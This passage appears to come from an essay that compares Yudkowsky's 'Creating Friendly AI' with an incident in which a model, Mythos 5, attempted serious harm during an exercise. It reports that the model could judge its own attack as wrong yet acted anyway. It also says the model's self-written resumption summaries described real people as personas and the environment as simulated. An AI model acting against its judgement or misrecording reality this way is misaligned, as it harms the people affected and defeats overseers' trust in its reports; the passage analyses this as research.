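The AI in *Creating Friendly AI* could read and rewrite its own source code, and its programmers had given it an explicit supergoal. Mythos 5 could not change its own trained network during the exercise, and nobody had written a goal into it. Its worst run ended when it reached a limit on how much text it could process. The harm it attempted was serious, but of a kind that human criminals also attempt.

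The incident counts against the idea that an AI which can tell right from wrong when asked will act accordingly. Yudkowsky had put some hope in an AI that understood how people judge an action to be unfriendly. Mythos 5 could make that judgement about its own attack, at least when asked plainly, but the judgement did not control its actions. The incident doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that a properly built AI would leave loopholes alone, because nobody has built an AI to his design.

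The model could also influence its own later thinking in one modest way. It resumed work from summaries it had written, and until the investigators corrected them, these described real people as personas and parts of the real environment as simulated. Each time the model resumed from them, it took these mistakes as fact. A self-modifying AI could carry a mistake forward in its goals in the same way.
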